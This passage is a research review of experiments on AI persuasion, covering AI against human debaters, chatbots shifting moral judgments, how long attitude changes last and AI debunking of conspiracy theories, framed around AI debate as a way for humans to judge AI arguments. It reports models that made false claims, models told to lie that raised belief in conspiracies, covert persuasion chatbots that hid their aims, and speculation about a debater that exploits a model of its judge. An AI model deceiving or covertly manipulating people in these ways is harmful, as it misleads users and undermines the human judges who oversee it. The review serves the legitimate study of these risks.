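The best persuaders made the most factual claims. The best combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and 29.7% of its claims were false or misleading, compared with 16.0%. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

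The falsehoods look like a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Training for persuasion may have other side effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for persuading can start to misbehave in ways nobody asked for.

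Falsehoods may not make AI more persuasive, but they do not seem to make it less persuasive either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models, which were free to lie, argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. They could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and truth gave no consistent advantage. This is the symmetry test applied to questions that do have answers, and the participants showed little selective resistance.

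Two further results are more encouraging for debate. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, and in a debate the opponent is there to make such corrections. Telling the models to provide only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. In the ventilator case, developers could enforce such a rule for medical statistics, but not for the moral claim that the old have had their fair innings.

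### Against champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text for about 14 minutes without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

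| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They reached 9.7 points, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

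The AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from a conversation with a canvasser from a professional fundraising firm. However, giving away a few pence is a very small sacrifice.

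The most informative result for debate is that the AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So its advantage came from fitting in more arguments of the ordinary kind, and there is no sign here that it had found a new kind that works unusually well on people.

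Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Only the last explanation clearly describes an exploit, but listeners were poor at filtering what they heard. How many of a persuader's claims were false, as a share of the total, had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

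Reading time should limit this advantage. Tripling the number of claims added about 4 points. At that rate, adding another 4 would take over 100 claims and more than 5,000 words, which few people could read in 14 minutes, though a debate judge with a week to decide could read them all.

### Newer models

A third set of trials allows a rough comparison between generations of models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans, on the topics of the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. On immigration, the models raised the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and campaign adverts, so AI persuaders had improved.

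It is harder to tell whether the models were still improving. On the minimum wage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 moved 15.9% of people in August 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% in November. But the second trial was probably harder, because everyone in it started on the opposite side. Grok 4, the only model in both trials, fell from 12.7% to 10.7%. Relative to Grok 4, the newer models from the other three companies gained 1.5 to 4.8 points over their predecessors. The margin of error on each gain is about 5 points, so the results are consistent with either steady improvement or none.

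Chen and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that facts persuade. Across both topics, GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people when simply told to persuade and 11.0% when told to use information. When simply told to persuade, it often urged people to act, for instance by contacting a representative, and opinions tended to shift more in conversations where it did this more. If different models do best with different methods, limiting how many claims a person can read would not limit persuasion as a whole.

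### Shifts and changes of side

For debate, the number of people who switch sides matters more than the average shift. Suppose 100 judges use a 0 to 100 scale to rate a rule that allocates ventilators by age, and a rating above 50 counts as approval. In every row below, a debater raises the average rating by 10 points.

| Starting ratings | How people move | Approve before | Approve after |
|---|---|---|---|
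| Everyone at 45 | Everyone by 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Bell curve around 45, standard deviation 25 | Everyone by 10 | 42 | 58 |
| Half at 10, half at 85 | Everyone by 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Everyone at 20 | Everyone by 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone at 20 | One person in five by 50 | 0 | 20 |

The same 10-point shift in opinion can change every verdict or none. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, describes a milder case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He compares a shift of this size to walking into a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

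The last row may be closest to what happens in practice. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. They sorted the ratings of 84 people into two groups. One group of 44 people moved by about 4 points on average, and the other 40 people moved by about 44 points. They sorted people mostly by how far they moved, which would tend to produce a low group and a high group even if movement varied smoothly. Still, hardly anyone in either group moved by close to the overall average of 23 points.

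In the trials against human experts, 48% of those who began opposed to a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some would have changed sides anyway, but their share should be about the same whoever the persuader was, so it cannot explain the AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points.

### Familiar candidates and unfamiliar policies

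Few people have a settled view on most of the 707 issues in the first set of trials, but many have one on presidential candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a leading candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that talking for about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This is more than political adverts usually achieve, but well under half the average effect on policy issues. Science Media Centre Spain notes that the effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and that the researchers did not measure how people voted.

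The gap fits the idea that entrenched opinions are harder to change, as well as Kalla and Broockman's contrast between ballot measures and general elections. However, the trials also differed in country, model and instructions. Velez and Liu's results fit the idea less well. Their longer counterarguments moved people by the equivalent of about 8.5 points out of 100 on the issue each person cared about most, though some may not have held their views firmly.

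Persuasion may also weaken opinions more easily than it strengthens them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views but could not make them more confident. If a debater lowers a judge's confidence without changing the verdict, the outcome is the same, but the judge may be easier to persuade with the next argument.

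### One conversation against eight weeks

The longest exposure in this literature produced the smallest effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

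Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If opinions had followed a bell curve centred on the line between yes and no, a shift of 0.36 would have moved about 14% of people across it. The actual figure may have been higher because unusually many people started close to the line.

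Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. The economist Karthik Tadepalli agrees in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He points to an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters in 2026 and got replies from only 1.7% of them. He also suspects that people who volunteer for persuasion studies do not hold their beliefs very strongly.

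The failed texts and the eight-week result are not very reassuring about debate, because a judge has agreed to read everything both sides write. Debate is more like the open conversation, which had the large effect. Unlike participants in these trials, though, a judge also reads an opponent's reply. Tadepalli's suspicion about volunteers matters more here, because if he is right, judges with firm views could be much harder to move than the averages suggest.

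### The search that nobody has run

All of these persuaders searched through very few arguments. Choosing the best of 12 or 20 replies falls in the first row of the toy model's table, where a ceiling on exploits makes almost no difference. The trials against human experts did not select among drafts. A superhuman debater might test thousands of arguments on a model of a judge it knew well, but no published trial has done this. The finding that personalization adds less than half a point comes from models that had a short profile of each participant, so it is weak evidence about such a search.

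The search would need a good model of the person. Many researchers use a language model to play someone being persuaded, but it is a poor substitute. Moore and colleagues tested two such stand-ins against a persuader that only repeated, in every message, that the statement was true or false. This persuader ranked first out of six with one stand-in and second with the other, ahead of most of the leading models. In one case it moved the stand-in's belief that governments should be allowed to censor the internet by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 1.

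A debater trained against a stand-in like that would learn to repeat itself, and its failure with real people would not show that people resist persuasion. Moore and colleagues built a better stand-in, which keeps track of a person's related beliefs and updates them after each message. Repetition was the least effective tactic against it. However, it predicted how particular people would respond only slightly more accurately than the other two stand-ins did, and it had data from just one conversation per person. A debate system that used the same judges for months would have far more data on each judge to learn from.

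## What chatbots have done to moral judgments

Most trials of AI persuasion have measured attitudes to policies such as the minimum wage. A smaller group of experiments has measured how chatbots affect moral judgments, such as whether it is right to kill one person to save five. These experiments come closest to testing how a debater could affect a judge's moral judgments, but in nearly all of them people heard only one side.

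### Advice for and against the same act

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then had 1,851 Americans each read one of these answers before judging either Switch, the trolley case in which someone diverts the trolley, or Push, in which someone pushes a man in front of it.

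The advice changed participants' verdicts on both cases and reversed the majority verdict on Push. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% of people who read advice for the sacrifice approved of pushing the man, compared with 25% of people who read advice against it. Yet 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without advice. The verdicts they thought they would have given without it also differed depending on which advice they had read.

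These figures cover only the 767 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who skimmed the answer and ignored it would mostly have been excluded, so the effect on a typical reader was probably smaller. The figures may be more relevant to debate judges, who are supposed to read carefully.

In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether it was the chatbot's reasons that had persuaded people. They gave some people the full answer and others only the sentence containing the recommendation. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the analysis approved of pushing the man.

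| Adviser | Reasons given | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |

Removing the reasons from ChatGPT's advice made no detectable difference to how many people followed it. Those who followed the advice did find it more plausible when it came with reasons, rating it 4.3 out of 6 instead of 3.5. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that lets them escape it.

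In a debate, the judge gets two opposite recommendations, so neither offers an easy way to decide. If a bare recommendation caused most of the change in people's judgments in these experiments, they overstate how much the same chatbot could sway a judge when facing an opponent. A changed verdict would then also be weak evidence of the argument's quality.

### After people have taken a side

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested people who had already given a verdict, whereas Krügel and colleagues' participants read the advice before giving one. In Japan, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over judged Switch and Push, then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing five arguments against their answer. When they judged the cases again, 32% reversed their verdict on Switch and 37% on Push.

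No comparison group judged the cases twice without a counterargument, and some verdicts change even without one. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% changed within a week. Tamura's participants answered twice in the same session, which left less time for their views to drift but more room for social pressure. An experimenter reminded them of their first answer, showed them the counterargument and had them read it aloud. Some may have changed their answer because they thought the experimenter expected it (a demand effect).

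People who had found a case difficult were more likely to reverse their verdict on it. On Switch, people who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to reverse it. Trust in AI and earlier use of chatbots did not predict reversals in either case. These results fit the idea that people are persuaded mainly where they hold their own view weakly, but the people compared may also have differed in other ways.

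*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a debate, because its participants heard both sides. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with an assistant that was either a humanoid robot or a person. They then had to decide how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (4 million deaths).

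Each cadet chose three times: first alone, then after the assistant advised minimizing total deaths, and again after it advised minimizing civilian deaths. The first advice changed the choices of 30 cadets, and it made no difference whether a robot or a person gave it. After the second advice, 28 of those 30 changed again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with the option they had first chosen.

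Hearing the other side therefore undid most of the first shift. But the advice always came in the same order, so the cadets may have followed whichever came last, or the second piece may have been closer to their existing views. Most had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, and nearly all whose final judgment differed from their first had moved further in that direction. An adviser that contradicts itself may also lose its listeners' trust, whereas a debater can stick to one position.

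In the first shift, the cadets' median choice moved from option 2 to option 3 on the five-option scale, although the advice favoured option 5. One cadet accepted part of the argument but did not choose option 5, explaining that killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

### Separating two moral inclinations

Someone who approves of pushing the man in a trolley case may care a great deal about the five lives, or may simply not mind killing, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) separates these possibilities with process dissociation, a method from memory research. The method estimates a utilitarian inclination (*U*), the tendency to choose the best outcome, and a deontological inclination (*D*), the tendency to reject causing harm whatever the outcome.

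The method uses pairs of dilemmas. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes one pair in which a driver can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving. In the *incongruent* version, the driver would hit an old woman instead. Deontological and utilitarian inclinations then conflict, because swerving harms someone but saves more people. In the *congruent* version, the driver would swerve into a group of children, so both inclinations favour staying on course.

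The calculation assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer with probability *U*. If they don't, the aversion to harm decides it with probability *D*, and otherwise the person accepts the harm. Let *C* be the share of congruent dilemmas in which the person rejects the harmful act, and *I* the share of incongruent ones. Then

*C* = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*I* = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and rearranging the second gives *D*:

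*U* = *C* − *I*

*D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

Suppose a woman answers ten dilemmas of each type, then answers them again after talking to a chatbot. The table shows her first scores and two possible results.

| | Congruent acts rejected | Incongruent acts rejected | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| After, if outcomes matter more to her | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
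| After, if harm repels her more | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In the last row she rejects one more act of each type, so her *U* stays the same, although a simple count of her answers to the incongruent dilemmas would make her look less concerned with outcomes. The second row shows a drawback, which is that her *D* falls even though she changed only her answers where harm does more good. This happens because the formula for *D* contains *U*.

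Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a distracting mental task lowered only *U*, while encouraging empathy raised only *D*. Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* reports that people with more psychopathic traits approved of more sacrifices because their *D* was lower, not because their *U* was higher.

But the scores are imprecise for any one person. Psychologists gave nine pairs of these dilemmas to 1,010 people and compared scores from random halves of the set. The reliability was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averages over large groups are more precise. The scores also depend on the dilemmas used. Ludwig and colleagues found higher *D* and lower *U* when the harm was a means to the good outcome than when it was a side effect. They add that neither score implies that someone has consciously adopted a moral philosophy.

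### A chatbot with principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used these scores to test whether a chatbot can pass on its moral outlook. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one of two sets of instructions. One version reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other from consequences. The 124 participants went through three rounds:

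1. They judged 20 dilemmas alone.
2. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with the version they had drawn at random, then judged it.
3. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

Each person had about 50 exchanges with the chatbot, or two to three per dilemma. The table gives average scores, which Lyu and colleagues standardized so that 0 is roughly the mean and 1 is about one standard deviation above it.

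| Chatbot's principles | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | *D* | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules | *U* | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | *D* | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | *U* | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each version raised the inclination that matched its instructions and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 on *D* and 0.98 on *U*. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. With about 60 people in each group, the plausible ranges for these later figures are wide, from 0.2 to 0.9 for *D* and from 0.4 to 1.1 for *U*.

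Participants were randomly assigned to one of the two chatbot versions, and both groups answered the same questions the same number of times, so neither practice nor natural drift should explain the difference between the groups. Because both groups encountered a persuasive chatbot, the comparison also works as a symmetry test, and it showed that the verdicts depended partly on which side the chatbot took.

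The lasting difference has at least two possible explanations. Lyu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that participants had internalized the chatbot's arguments. But the third round used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed in the second, so participants may have remembered their answers and repeated them to be consistent, without having adopted any general principle. New dilemmas in the third round would have separated the two explanations.

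Demand effects could also contribute, and random assignment doesn't remove them, because each group could guess a different expected answer from its chatbot. Judging alone two weeks later should reduce the pressure to agree, but participants still knew that researchers would read their answers. Finally, 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three rounds. If people who disliked the chatbot's reasoning were more likely to leave, those who remained would look easier to persuade.

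### From dilemmas to policies

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the effect extended beyond the dilemmas. They assigned 274 Americans to one of the two versions or to a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with the control group, the rule-based version raised *D* (*d* = 0.77) and lowered *U* (*d* = 0.75). The version that reasoned from consequences raised *U* (*d* = 0.67) and had no clear effect on *D*. So both versions changed people's answers, which the first experiment could not show because it had no control group.

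Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, from legal euthanasia and compulsory vaccination to the torture of terrorists, on a scale from 1 to 7. The version that reasoned from consequences had no detectable effect on these ratings through *U*. The rule-based version seemed to lower agreement with 10 of the policies, and willingness to vote for each of the 11, by raising *D*. The affected policies included some that appeal to the left and some that appeal to the right. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who worry more about doing harm may prefer to leave existing rules alone.

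These results come from mediation analysis, which multiplies two numbers. The rule-based version raised *D* by 0.63 compared with the control group, and each extra point of *D* was associated with about 0.8 points less support for free choice on abortion. The product is an indirect effect of about −0.5 points.

The experiment establishes the first number as a causal effect because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but the second is only a correlation. Religious people, for instance, might both score higher on *D* and oppose abortion, in which case raising someone's *D* in a conversation need not change their view of abortion. Comparing the two groups' average support for each policy would be a more direct test, but the main findings are all indirect effects. The policies may also not have been entirely new topics, since the standard set of dilemmas includes cases about abortion,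 torture and a vaccine, some of which participants had probably just discussed with the chatbot.

### Pushing ratings up and down

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts were everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

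For four of the acts, the chatbot received the person's first rating and tried to change it, arguing for more leniency if the rating was above 5 and for more strictness if it was below 5. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was trying to move the rating. After rating the other four acts, participants chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. These shifts are equivalent to about 16 and 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. Neither average crossed the midpoint. Only 26 people contributed to these figures, because many participants had not rated anything low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

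The rule for choosing the direction creates a problem called regression to the mean, the same drift towards the middle that could explain part of the shift in the torture experiment. Low first ratings tend to rise the next time and high ones to fall, which are the directions in which the chatbot pushed. If *r* is the correlation between ratings on two occasions, the rating to expect with no persuasion at all is

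second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average).

The participants' first ratings averaged about 6. The last two columns of the table show what regression alone would produce for two assumed values of *r*.

| Chatbot argued for | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later | Regression, *r* = 0.6 | Regression, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
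| Leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

If *r* were 0.6, regression to the mean could explain most of the change after two weeks. At 0.8, it would explain less than half of the rise and more than half of the fall.

The average rating of acts followed by neutral chat stayed at 5.4 throughout, which doesn't rule out regression to the mean. Low ratings tend to rise and high ones tend to fall, so the changes could cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues therefore split these acts by whether the first rating was above or below 5.

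Five minutes after the first rating, neither half had changed significantly, and the acts that people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot had moved further. The immediate effect is therefore probably real, though the evidence for leniency is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

The two-week result is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, scores for undiscussed acts that people had first rated above 5 fell significantly, while scores for the discussed ones held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. It could equally mean that the change in undiscussed acts was catching up with the change in discussed ones, which would shrink the chatbot's effect. Comparing the total change from first rating to last, for discussed and undiscussed acts that started on the same side of 5, would settle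 this, but Teng and colleagues compared only consecutive ratings.

They also conclude that participants did not notice the manipulation, because people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone can realize that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it as likeable as one that chats about cats. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

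The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Someone who comes to think an act is worse might be expected to want a harsher punishment. People can reasonably judge wrongness and punishment separately, and the chatbot's instructions did not mention punishment, but the result gives little sign that people were applying a new moral standard to related judgments.

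### How many verdicts changed sides

Some people in Teng and colleagues' experiment probably crossed the midpoint of 5, although neither average did. After an argument for strictness, ratings averaged 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If they followed a bell curve, about a third of people ended above 5. After an argument for leniency, only about 2% would have ended below 5, because most had started far from the midpoint.

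The largest reversals were on Push. Most people normally oppose pushing the man, but in the second experiment by Krügel and colleagues, at least 70% approved after reading advice to push him. This shows that advice can overturn a common verdict, at least when people read it before answering and hear nothing from the other side. But there are serious reasons both for and against pushing, so approving is not clearly an error. A person could come to approve by giving more weight to the five lives, without giving up any value.

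Lyu and colleagues' results fit that description, because their chatbot made outcomes count for more without clearly weakening people's aversion to harm. A change of values would be easier to recognize if people also endorsed different general standards or judged unfamiliar cases differently. The policy ratings come closest to testing this, but they are inconclusive.

None of these trials tested arbitrary control, the ability to lead people to almost any value position. The chatbots argued for saving more lives or for not using a person as a means, for fewer deaths overall or fewer civilian deaths, and for judging a teacher with a ruler somewhat more strictly or more leniently. Many reasonable people already hold each of these views. No trial asked a chatbot to win approval for a position like refusing ventilators to patients of one religion, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could.

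The chatbots, which were the 2022 version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and a Chinese model, Doubao 1.5, were also weak by current standards. Nobody had trained them on which arguments changed people's verdicts. A debater trained to win would have that advantage, but it would also face an opponent. The cadets' return to their first choices suggests that an opponent could make a large difference.

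## How long changes of attitude last

A brief shift in a judge's opinion is enough to win a debate. If the shift lasts and the same person judges another debate a week later, they will start it with different views.

How much carries over depends on how fast the change fades. Suppose a judge hears one debate a month, each debate moves the judge's opinion by *E* points in the same direction, and a share *r* of any movement is left a month later. After many debates, the judge will start each new one already displaced by

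*E* × *r* / (1 − *r*) points.

If *E* is 10 and 40% is left after a month, the displacement is 6.7 points. If 80% is left, it is 40 points, which would be enough to decide many debates in advance. The formula holds only if every debate pushes the same way and new shifts simply add to old ones. The eight-week trial of a covert chatbot gives some reason to doubt the second condition, since repeated arguments barely changed anyone's views.

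### What makes a change last

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, the best-known psychological account, predicts that people who think hard about a message will keep their new opinion longer than people who respond to a superficial cue, such as the number of arguments. People who think an argument through come up with their own reasons, which are easier to remember than someone else's. They also connect the new opinion to other beliefs, which they would have to revise if they gave it up. The choice blindness experiments fit the first explanation, because people who had to explain a false answer changed their views more than people who only confirmed it.

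People may return to their old view because they forget the argument, meet a counterargument, or go home to friends and family who never heard the argument. The thinking of American prisoners in Korea returned to normal after they went home. A judge who accepts the fair innings argument may similarly abandon it after a month among relatives in their seventies.

On this theory, debate should produce fairly durable changes of attitude, because judges have to think and have already heard the opponent's best objections to the view they end up holding.

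### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The most striking evidence of lasting change comes from canvassing. In December 2014, Miami-Dade County passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Campaigners feared a backlash and sent 56 canvassers door to door. Two political scientists ran the campaign as a randomized trial.

They first recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like an unrelated series of surveys. Canvassers talked to half of the voters about transgender people and to the other half about recycling. About 500 people came to the door. The conversation about transgender people lasted around ten minutes and had the voter do much of the talking:

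1. The canvasser asked for the voter's views and showed a video with arguments on both sides.
2. The voter described a time when other people had judged them for being different.
3. The canvasser encouraged the voter to see a similarity with what transgender people go through.
4. The voter said whether the conversation had changed their mind.

Voters' feelings towards transgender people became about 10 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians improved by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The group that had discussed transgender people was still more accepting in every follow-up survey, including the last one three months later.

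Six weeks after the conversations, the researchers also showed everyone an advert from a campaign against a similar law elsewhere. Just before the advert, support for the Miami law was 0.36 points higher in the canvassed group than in the recycling group, on a scale from −3 to +3. The advert lowered support in both groups, but the gap was still 0.40. By three months the advert's effect had worn off, and the gap was 0.30.

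The evidence on support for the law is weaker than the evidence on feelings. The groups did not differ in their support at three days or three weeks, and a gap appeared only once the survey explained what "transgender" means. The gaps after the advert and at three months were statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. An advert is also easier to resist than a debater, who can reply to what the canvasser said.

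Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, tested which part of a canvassing conversation changes attitudes. Across three experiments, 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States about transgender people or unauthorized immigrants. In one experiment, some voters heard only arguments, while others heard the same arguments and also exchanged personal stories with a canvasser who did not judge them. Arguments alone had no effect. Conversations with stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, though the effect was small (*d* = 0.08).

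Kalla and Broockman's later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), separated three kinds of storytelling that the earlier conversations had combined. The evidence was strongest for "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the other group. This fits poorly with the idea that people must supply their own reasons for a change to last, although a story may prompt reasons that the listener never says aloud. A debater who describes a child's birthday party uses a similar method, and a rule against false statements would not prevent it.

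### A class on eating meat

Moral philosophy classes rely more on argument. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article and discussed the topic with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes, and could also watch a related video.

Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The share of the first group's campus restaurant purchases containing meat also fell from 52% to 45%, while the other group's stayed at 52%. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound during the two months of data. The researchers measured purchases from receipts, so the drop can't be explained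 by students telling them what they wanted to hear.

The argument itself may not have caused the change. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected rational argument least and social influence most, since classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned that they were vegetarian. His two co-authors thought reason might have mattered more. The psychologist Nina Strohminger warned that another nudge might reverse the effect. A second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), showed a video with factory farm footage to only half of its 730 students, to separate the video's effect from that of the reading and discussion.

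### Conspiracy theories

The longest-lasting effect of a language model so far is on beliefs about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else.

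In the first experiment, people who discussed their theory lowered their belief in it by 16.8 points more than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. More than a quarter of them no longer leaned towards believing it, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not detectably shrunk after ten days or two months, and any loss was probably no more than about 2 points. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world.

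In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the paper's public data contained extra rows from a merging error and that the analysis had not screened participants as described. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 748 and 1,346 people in the two experiments. Belief still fell by about 20% of its starting level, and the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

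Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, later used the same method with 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 election. Their confidence in this belief fell, and it fell most among those who had believed it most strongly. Tailoring the conversation to a person's values worked no better than tailoring it to the information they cited.

A judge's next debate will usually be about something new, so it matters whether a change of attitude carries over to other questions. The evidence that it does is mixed. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a debunking model within days of each event reduced belief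 in conspiracy theories about it by about 7 points. Two months after the first event, police arrested another would-be assassin of Trump, and people who had talked to the model had about half the odds of suspecting that the truth would stay hidden. The researchers found no such effect when they asked participants in the Kirk experiment about a later church shooting in Michigan, though belief in conspiracies in general was about 3 points lower.

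People may also keep a corrected belief without getting better at spotting false claims on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks. Participants spotted false claims better with an AI's help, but their accuracy when they later worked alone declined from week to week.

The dialogue can also strengthen belief in a conspiracy. In one of the experiments in which Costello and colleagues let a model lie, it raised belief by 13.6 points in one group and lowered it by 12.1 points in another. A correction then lowered the misled group's belief by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. Because research ethics requires an immediate correction, nobody knows whether the false beliefs would have lasted as long as the true ones.

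### Opinions about policy

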